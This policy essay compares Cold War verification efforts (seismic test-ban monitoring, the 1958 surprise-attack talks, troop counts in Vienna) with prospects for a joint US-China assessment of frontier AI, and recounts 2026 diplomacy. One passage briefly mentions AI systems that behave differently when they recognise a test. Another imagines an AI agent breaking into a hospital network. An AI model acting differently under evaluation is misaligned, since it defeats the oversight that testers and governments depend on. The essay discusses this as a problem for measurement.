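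The experts of 1958 had been lucky, because the first-motion method proved very unreliable. A better method, based on surface waves, emerged from 1963 onwards. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong deep waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large.

A formula caused trouble too. American experts related the magnitude of the waves, *m*, to the force of the explosion in kilotons, *Y*, with

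*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*

In early 1960 both governments were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, or about 19 kilotons by the formula. At the main Soviet test site, however, the relation later proved to be *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so magnitude 4.75 meant only 2.5 kilotons. Moscow had given evidence of this difference in March 1960, when it reported that 660 tons of TNT in Central Asia had shaken the ground as much as five kilotons would in Nevada. The report was about right, but Latter would not accept it without confirmation.

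By early 1963 the United States wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They settled for a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

The new data left intact the experts' principle that inspectors must check whatever the instruments could not resolve. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*, Farley, a department official, argued in January 1959 that this principle was binding, but the experts' estimate of how many events instruments could identify was not. Similarly, if rivals on an AI panel agree on how to test a model and what to do about an unclear result, a surprising score need not force them to renegotiate everything.

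### The conference on surprise attack

A second conference, on how to prevent a surprise attack, opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958 with delegations from five NATO and five Warsaw Pact countries. It adjourned on 18 December with no date set for resuming, and the delegations had not even agreed on an agenda, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*.

The American delegation, led by William Foster, wanted to repeat the summer's approach and discuss only the techniques of inspection. The Soviet government, in a note printed in TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), called the subject useless without steps towards disarmament. Foster would speak only of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack. Vasily Kuznetsov, who led the Soviet delegation, spoke of "preventing" it, and wanted a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to military bases on foreign soil.

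Washington had good warning that this might happen. In July, James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote in *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles* that the problem was "wholly different in kind and in magnitude" from monitoring a test ban. He said aerial surveillance could give at most about 30 minutes' warning of a long-range missile, the length of its flight. To gain more time, observers would have to watch for preparations, but seeing that a rival had fuelled its missiles would not tell them whether it meant to fire.

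An official working group, which included the bomber general Curtis LeMay, concluded that the talks could not deal with the threat unless they also covered limits on forces, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted on inspection alone. Minshull (1958), in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, reported that military officers were saying in private that the "technical success" of the first conference that summer had forced the United States to stop testing before any inspection system existed, and that they did not want to repeat the experience at the second.

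At the end of the conference, Kuznetsov said that the West had turned it into "a means of preparing a surprise attack". This was propaganda, but an American delegate had a similar fear. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, the chemist George Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that inspection would reveal how American forces were deployed, how they were protected and how ready they were. If inspection then failed to give warning, the Soviets would have gained a great advantage. Kistiakowsky had privately doubted inspection while the delegation was submitting papers in favour of it. The scientists and officers around him came to think that inspection made sense only if combined with limits on arms, which was closer to the Soviet position than to their own instructions.

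The delegates still formed impressions of each other, and some were wrong. Foster told Dulles that his delegation had learned how much Moscow relied on secrecy, which protected its missile bases as effectively as concrete would. But Kistiakowsky came home believing that the Soviet Union already had an operational force of long-range missiles. American intelligence estimates did not support this, and beliefs like it added to fears of a missile gap.

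The fear of a hidden AI breakthrough resembles the problem of surprise attack more than that of the test ban. An assessment can show what a model does in a test, but not what a government intends to do with it. An inspection thorough enough to give real warning would also show a rival how the laboratory protects its models, and so how to steal or sabotage them. Governments may also want different things from a meeting. If one wants to discuss benchmarks and the other wants to discuss who may buy advanced chips, they could spend six weeks on the agenda, as the delegates did in 1958.

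### Twenty years of practice with earthquakes

In July 1976 the UN-linked disarmament committee in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts with the modest task of studying how countries could work together to detect seismic events and identify their causes. The group's full title mentions neither nuclear weapons nor a treaty. By August 1991 the group was holding its 32nd session, chaired by Ola Dahlman of Sweden, according to the committee's successor, the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Dahlman was still chairing the group at its 45th session in August 1996, according to the Conference's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session* (1996).

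The group's members, who came from East, West and neutral countries, had to design a way for countries to pool their seismic records, and they repeatedly tested it. *Keynote on the History of the Treaty Verification Regime* (Console, 2025) lists three joint trials. In the first, in 1984, countries exchanged mainly basic measurements from their recordings, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged the recordings themselves on a large scale, so that scientists elsewhere could redo the analysis. The third began in 1995 and ran continuously, with an international data centre that combined the results.

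The group could use earthquakes to measure how well its system worked without any country revealing a weapon, because earthquakes happen every day and instruments in rival countries record them. If a station reported an earthquake late or put it in the wrong place, the other countries' records would show the mistake.

The underlying science was also much firmer than in 1958. After the failure over Hardtack II, the United States had paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations, mostly in other countries, which recorded earthquakes and nuclear tests for decades. Two surprising explosions had tripled the evidence in 1958, but by the 1990s two more would have added only about a tenth of one percent. The design for the third trial used only about 20 arrays (clusters of instruments) and 30 single stations, yet its designers expected it to detect much smaller events than the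 experts of 1960 had thought possible with 170 posts.

For most of this time the work had no effect. Governments considered a full test ban again in the late 1970s and then put it off. They returned to it in January 1994, when a negotiating committee met in Geneva with a mandate backed by the UN General Assembly, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). Under the mandate, which the Institute also reprints, the negotiators had to take the scientists' work into account. *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) drew lessons from the third trial for the treaty's monitoring system while the talks were still under way. Governments signed the treaty in September 1996.

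The scientists did not persuade governments to stop testing. The Cold War had to end first, and the scientists had a tested design ready when it did. Even then, governments could accept a shared measurement and still decline to be bound by the treaty it was meant to make possible. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, according to the CTBTO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

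The closest AI equivalent to an earthquake is an open-weight model, because American and Chinese institutes can both test the same copy. They would learn whether their methods agree before having to apply them to a model that one side wanted to hide. The comparison is limited because an unreleased model emits no signal like the seismic waves that even a secret nuclear test sends through a rival's territory.

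### Counting soldiers in Vienna

The talks on mutual and balanced force reductions (MBFR), held in Vienna from 1973 to 1989, aimed to cut forces in Central Europe. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes weekly meetings between twelve NATO and seven Warsaw Pact countries. The two sides never agreed on how many soldiers the East had.

Agreeing on a troop count was so difficult because each side knew the count would determine how many soldiers it had to remove. NATO wanted equal totals. Under a limit of 700,000 soldiers, for example, the East would have to remove 100,000 if it admitted to having 800,000, and 250,000 if it admitted to having 950,000. In 1976 the East gave its own figure for ground troops, which was roughly 150,000 below the Western estimate. Western governments had little reason to trust a figure that would make Moscow's cuts so much smaller, and Moscow could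 say that the higher figure came from its enemies' spies.

The Western figures were also uncertain. In July 1973, before the talks had properly begun, two White House officials warned in a memorandum, quoted in an official *Editorial Note*, that the American data was "turning to jelly". The CIA had just found 70,000, and possibly 120,000, more Soviet ground troops than it had previously reported. NATO members also disagreed among themselves. A document in the CIA's released files instructs an American delegation to register a dissent if an allied conference voted for totals much higher than those agreed in June.

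The two sides also disagreed about which countries the troop count should cover. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*, the Soviet side wanted to leave out Hungary, where it had some 40,000 troops, unless NATO's forces in Italy were counted too. Counting AI chips raises a similar problem, because Chinese companies rent many of their chips in other countries. A government that expected the count to lead to limits would argue for whichever rule made its own total smaller.

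Even honest counts could support opposite conclusions. In November 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* compared NATO's new figures with those of a London research institute. The institute counted slightly more troops for NATO (2.34 million to 2.14 million) and far more tanks for the Warsaw Pact (53,000 to 22,200). The East could cite the troop figures to claim parity, while NATO could cite the tank figures to claim it was outnumbered. Bluth, who studied the Eastern archives, found that Soviet commanders in the 1980s believed the balance was shifting towards the West. Their claim of parity may therefore have been partly sincere, although they were also trying to preserve their advantages.

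The East finally published detailed figures in January 1989. The *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, telling his allies that they had to be truthful because the enemy already knew the real figures, and a false report would only expose them as liars. National intelligence had made honesty the safer choice, and outside tests of released models may also make honesty safer for AI companies tempted to exaggerate.

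Publication still did not settle the dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* quotes John Galvin, NATO's commander, rejecting the claim of rough parity but welcoming a better understanding of the other side's view. Governments made progress by changing what they asked for. An American paper in the CIA's files describes a plan to stop insisting on agreed troop numbers before a treaty if Moscow would accept effective verification. The talks that replaced MBFR produced a 1990 treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, which inspectors could count themselves.

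### Why the seismologists succeeded

A narrow question helped the seismologists, but it does not fully explain their success. Negotiators could not agree on the number of soldiers in sixteen years of talks, though few questions are narrower. The surprise attack conference failed partly because the Americans had made the question too narrow to be worth answering. A question seems to work when both sides want to know the answer and neither loses much by it, and few governments stood to lose anything over the location of an earthquake.

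Shared instruments mattered more. In 1959 Soviet scientists could dismiss the Hardtack II data because only Americans had collected it, using equipment the conference had not approved. A year later Latter dismissed a correct Soviet measurement for much the same reason. Once countries exchanged raw recordings, a scientist who doubted a result could redo the analysis. American and Chinese AI testers cannot yet check each other's results this way. The American government's strongest evidence that China is behind comes partly from a benchmark that the government wrote and has not published.

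Repeated meetings help only if people also repeat the measurement. The Vienna delegates met hundreds of times and mostly restated their positions, while the seismologists ran their system, found out what went wrong and ran it again. The seismologists also gathered so much evidence that no single test could overturn it. The experts of 1958 lacked that protection because they had given a single number based on one explosion. If they had published a range, or a date for revising the number, the new data might have looked like progress and given their critics less to use against them.

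Four cases are too few to separate these causes cleanly. The seismologists also had an easier task, because for most of the time they worked no treaty depended on their results, and so no government had much reason to obstruct them. An AI assessment might do well to start the same way, by working on methods of measurement before a crisis. If the same experts were first asked in the middle of a scare, they would face the pressures that experts faced in 1959.

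### Speed and companies

The experts' figure of five kilotons lasted four and a half months, from August 1958 to January 1959, which is almost exactly how long AI time horizons have recently taken to double. New evidence made the joint finding outdated before governments could use it, which happened once in seismology but is normal in AI.

The seismologists were also measuring something that stayed the same. An explosion of a given size in a given rock shook the ground the same way in 1996 as in 1958, so each trial's results added to those of the last. AI tests soon stop being useful as models improve, so rivals would have to agree on a procedure for writing and replacing them, not just on particular tests. But AI trials could be run sooner and more often. The seismologists waited eight years for their first trial and seven more for their second. Two institutes could test an open-weight model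 within days of its release and repeat this with the next one, so they might build up a common record in a year or two.

A larger difference is that much of the best evidence on frontier AI belongs to companies. In all four Cold War cases, governments owned the weapons and most of the evidence, so when American officials decided on 30 December 1958 to give Moscow the Hardtack II findings, Wadsworth could deliver them six days later. AI companies may refuse to share their evidence for commercial reasons, even when their government would like to reassure a rival. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report are a mild example, since Anthropic had invited METR in.

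Cold War assessments also relied on experts with a stake in the answer. Harold Brown of the Livermore laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons, helped to calculate that the test ban would need 650 stations. Livermore's director later urged the Senate to reject even the limited treaty of 1963. The government needed such people because few others understood the bombs, and AI panels need company researchers for the same reason. But Eisenhower also had his own science advisers, who could see the secret data and disagreed with the weapons designers. An AI assessment would likewise need people who could see the companies' evidence and had no stake in what it showed.

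## Whether the United States and China would accept a common assessment

Governments can accept an assessment to different degrees. They can take part by sending experts or commenting on drafts, endorse the result by voting for it or putting their name to it, and act on a finding by changing a plan. A government that takes one of these steps may not take the next. In 1958 the United States sent scientists to Geneva and proposed test ban talks based on their report, but abandoned the report's main figure within five months. American and Chinese experts have both taken part in the existing assessments of AI, but the two governments differ on whether to endorse them, and there is very little sign that either has acted on one.

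### The American record

The United States was among the 30 countries that backed the first full International AI Safety Report. The report came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump returned to office, so the Biden administration had made the decision to back it. A year later the Trump administration declined to back the second edition, as Yoshua Bengio confirmed to TIME magazine. American officials had commented on earlier drafts. It is unclear whether they disliked the contents or wanted fewer international commitments.

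The administration was more open about its reasons at the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the Associated Press. Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel had not yet published anything, so the United States was objecting to the institution rather than its science. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had taken the same position in September 2025, when he told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

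The United States took part at working level when all 193 UN members met in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss the panel's first report, according to Tanner and colleagues. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty, while the European Union's speaker asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Strickland's themes suggest that the administration saw the meeting as a place to promote its AI policy and had little interest in a common account of the evidence.

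Trump went further on 19 November, in a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, has "globalist" where Bloomberg has "robust". Anadolu's wording would mean that he was rejecting international rules in particular, while Bloomberg's would mean that he was rejecting strong rules of any kind, including international ones.

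Neither version rules out an assessment. Trump also told the leaders that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that governments must manage carefully, and in Anadolu's account he said that "we" must watch it. A shared assessment involves only watching, and his administration objects only when watching looks likely to lead to control.

### The Chinese record

China has endorsed both bodies. It nominated Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to advise on the first International AI Safety Report. It also nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. China voted for the UN panel, whose two Chinese members are Song Haitao, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business.

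Beijing's stated reason is that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated this on 28 September, calling for a fair and reasonable global system, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language service. He also said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. China has practical reasons to prefer the UN, where every country has one vote and most members are developing countries. A system they helped design would be less likely to shut China out than one Washington designed with its allies. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. China has made help with building that capacity its main offer to developing countries.

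China has also come closest to acting on an assessment. At a discussion Tanner and colleagues held in July, unnamed experts said that the risk categories of the International AI Safety Report (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) now appeared in Chinese AI law and were guiding work there to track those risks. This influence is real but limited, because a government can adopt a report's risk categories for its own regulators without believing what the report says about a rival. The participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before they saw evidence of AGI.

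China has given up very little by supporting these bodies, because neither can demand anything from a Chinese laboratory. Its votes show that it favors international assessments under the UN, but nobody has yet asked it to open its unreleased models to one, and the votes don't show that it would.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at an Asia-Pacific summit whose leaders' session the United States skipped. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and China plans to put the headquarters there. Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation. At its launch, they presented China as a partner that would help other countries develop AI, in contrast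 to an exclusive club.

The participants in the July discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined the organisation, which they described as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought Chinese developers had done more for other countries by releasing open-weight models than Chinese diplomats had.

The organisation does not assess frontier AI. If it began to, Washington could object for the same reason that Beijing can object to the UN panel's American data, and could add that the host government is one of the two rivals. The United States leads its own group, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by June and aims to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. Some participants feared that the two groups would together encourage countries to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. For assessment, the worst outcome would be a separate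 report from each camp, because a frightened official in either capital could then cite the more alarming one.

### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, and no second round followed. Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Officials in both countries had become more worried since April, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed an unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. Two months after the summit, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had still announced few details.

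The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during their eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry disclosed it afterwards, on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade talks were a convenient place to begin because they meet regularly and involve senior officials. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI dialogue, and the Treasury, which leads the American side, does not test models.

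Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except for what they call the subject. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese statement does not use it.

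The White House expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese government "in" November. Neither explained what would count as an incident or what one side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two armed forces were also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

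### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them.

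Bessent's offer comes closer to the purpose of a shared assessment than any other official statement from either country, but he offered to exchange testing methods, not results. If American and Chinese testers learned how the other side ran its tests, each could interpret the other's published scores with more confidence. Neither would learn anything about a model whose scores were secret.

Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The rule requires American licences for advanced chips going to customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It may produce better records of who uses computing power abroad, which are necessary for counting Chinese capacity. But the US government would hold those records, and China would hardly regard them as neutral.

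Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure it always stays under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant.

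The next day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement between the leaders. He said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work. Xinhua's account does not mention the agreement but includes Xi's general remark about human control.

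### Whether the November round took place

There is no clear public record that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither his later remarks nor Xinhua's account of the meeting describes a dialogue session. Officials may have met without announcing it, since China disclosed the September session only afterwards. Or the two governments may have decided the leaders' conversation was enough for November.

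In October, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on a discussion at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, where two specialists on Chinese AI set modest goals for the November round of talks. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, wanted the round to turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue and to find a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan, of Brookings, shared both hopes and thought them feasible. The public statements from Shenzhen contain no timetable for further rounds, no rules for using the incident channel, and nothing about exchanging testing practices, which Bessent had promised nine days earlier.

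Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. AI may not be at the top of that agenda. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen said that farm trade was easier to settle than AI or chip controls, and that early successes on easy subjects could build trust.

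### What the incident channel could become

Chan would start with "selective sharing". Each side would pass on a little information about incidents that worried it, some of it already public, without first negotiating what it had to disclose. This could begin at once, but it would leave each government free to keep quiet about the incidents that matter most.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a more formal, standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review each incident afterwards. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would work in subgroups under a coordinating group. Existing military channels would deal with AI used in the physical world, such as in weapons.

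Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel can therefore fail in the sort of crisis it is meant for, if one government shows its displeasure by refusing to use it.

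The review after each incident is the part of the proposal closest to a shared assessment. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's network. Experts from both countries could compare the company's records with the hospital's and report whether anyone had ordered the attack. They would answer one question about one event, using evidence that both sides had seen. A few successful reviews would give each government some experience with the other's experts.

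A hidden breakthrough would probably not qualify as an incident, because it could happen without anything going wrong. The governments could widen the channel so that either could ask about a rumoured advance. A denial would be credible only if it came with something the other side could check, such as an invitation to test the model in question.

### A report that keeps out of policy

Many supporters of shared assessments expect both governments to accept a scientific report as long as it stays out of policy. The UN panel's co-chairs work on this assumption.

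China's behaviour fits this view, but America's does not. The United States refused to endorse either body, although neither is supposed to recommend policies. In January 2026 Trump also ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC, which assesses climate science without recommending policies. Staying out of policy may be necessary to win American support, but it is not enough with this administration.

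There is better evidence that the administration would accept measurement it helped conduct. It has published several assessments of Chinese models through CAISI, one of them jointly with Britain, and it has agreed to discuss testing with Beijing. Lovelace's complaint about the influence of authoritarian governments would apply to any assessment that included China, and also to the bilateral dialogue. The administration agreed to the dialogue anyway, so its main fear is probably losing authority to an international body. It would be more likely to accept an assessment produced outside the UN that an American institute helped write.

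Within about a year, the United States went from backing the International AI Safety Report to refusing to back it, even though the chair was the same and the second edition focused more on the frontier risks that interest security officials. A future president could reverse that decision just as quickly, so Beijing would have reason to doubt that any American endorsement would outlast the president who gave it.

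### Talks between the two governments alone

The best argument for relying on a two-party exchange is that wider efforts have failed. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems. They suggested cooperating on incidents involving open-weight models and on reporting risks to the financial system. Chan argued in October that official talks matter especially on the Chinese side, because officials and experts there need a "green light from the top" before they can engage, and Xi has now given one in public.

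Nobody at the Brookings event expected much more than talk. Sheehan thought the best near-term result might be "short of cooperation and more than sort of this unbridled competition". He suggested technical exchanges on two problems: how to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI, and how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. Progress on the second problem would raise the detection rate of a shared assessment, and both countries could work on it without revealing their best models.

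James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, rejected arms control as a framework for now. He said the two countries see the risks too differently and negotiators lack the data. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. The lack of data is a reason to start with assessment, which could supply some of the data before anyone tried to negotiate limits.

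A purely bilateral exchange would leave other countries dependent on what the two powers chose to tell them. It would also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which gives no assurance about their successors.

So far the wider bodies have produced more. By early December 2026, they had issued three substantial reports despite American opposition, while the two governments had set up an incident channel but published no rules for it. Combining the two approaches would make sense. The two governments could jointly test open-weight models under the dialogue, and the International AI Safety Report could publish the results even if neither government endorsed the rest of its findings.

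### What the leader would give away

If the United States is ahead, it may see no reason to show China by how much. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. An official who sees the lead as a defence will be reluctant to do anything that might help a rival reduce it.

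American organisations already regularly publicise where they stand in AI. Companies announce their best scores on the day they release a model, and CAISI has estimated, in months, how far DeepSeek's V4 lagged behind. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen he was proud that America leads the world in AI. Those who are ahead often like to advertise their lead, but they have much more reason to hide how they gained it and what they have not yet released. A report could give the size of the gap without describing anyone's training methods.

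The argument also depends on the leader knowing that it is ahead. Estimates of the gap between released American and Chinese models in late 2026 ran from two to nine months, and American officials cannot test the models that Chinese laboratories keep to themselves. They can safely say nothing if the gap is nine months, but a secret Chinese model could have closed a gap of two, and it might be worth sharing some information about American systems to find out. The case for an exchange therefore gets stronger as the lead shrinks, although each side may also become more anxious to protect what it has.

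China has its own reasons to keep its position unclear. If an assessment found Chinese models close behind, American officials who want tighter chip controls would quote it. A finding that they were far behind would weaken China's claim to be the best partner for countries that want AI. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips, and Beijing gains nothing by confirming or correcting him. So an assessment that needed both governments to volunteer information could fail because China refused.

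### Relying on one's own intelligence

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued for talking to China as a matter of self-preservation. Speaking in San Francisco in July, she said dialogue was how the United States could "get visibility into where China is going" with AI, how it was getting there, and what had succeeded or failed. She said a country that cut itself off would lose the ability to understand the other side's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

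Chu's argument is useful because it does not depend on goodwill. An American official who thinks the UN panel is worthless and the Chinese government is hostile could still support the talks as a source of intelligence. Chu relies on her experience, not on a documented case in which talks corrected an estimate, and she left the post long before today's AI systems existed. Still, the 1958 Geneva conference offers some support for her argument, since the Western scientists who took part came home with a changed view of Soviet intentions.

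The same remarks would give a Chinese official a good reason to say as little as possible. If the Americans attend talks to find weaknesses to exploit, China's safest choice is to send a delegation that knows no secrets. Both governments may then keep talking for years, each hoping to learn more than it reveals, but share little that would help scientists write an assessment.

A good deal of evidence supports the view that states will trust only their own intelligence. The US government classifies its tests of American models' hacking abilities and part of its evidence on distillation. During the missile gap dispute, one American armed service refused to believe even the other American agencies. If a shared assessment found no breakthrough but a trusted spy reported one, a president would almost certainly act on the spy's report.

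But such direct conflicts may be rare. Spies have trouble learning about the same things as everyone else, including new training methods and models kept inside the lab, so a government will often have weak intelligence or none. A public assessment can then fill part of the gap, and a minister can quote it without revealing a source. If it included raw results, as the seismologists' exchanges did, American and Chinese agencies could also repeat the analysis in private.

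### Guterres's deadline

On 23 November, four days after Trump's speech in Shenzhen, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

Trump had just promised to prevent anything like this proposal. China can welcome it more easily, because it matches Beijing's call for a central UN role. Beijing would find it harder to accept if "independent oversight" meant that outsiders could examine Chinese laboratories.

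Secretary-General Guterres's call may also make the UN panel's work harder. If governments expect the panel's findings to become the basis for oversight, those that oppose the oversight will have more reason to dispute the findings. American officials already saw the panel as a step towards UN control of AI, and Guterres has now asked for something like what they feared.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, before the deadline. The Global Dialogue, where governments would most naturally discuss a framework, has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Participants in the July discussion agreed that American engagement would improve the chances of any international forum, but the United States has so far shown more interest in its talks with China.
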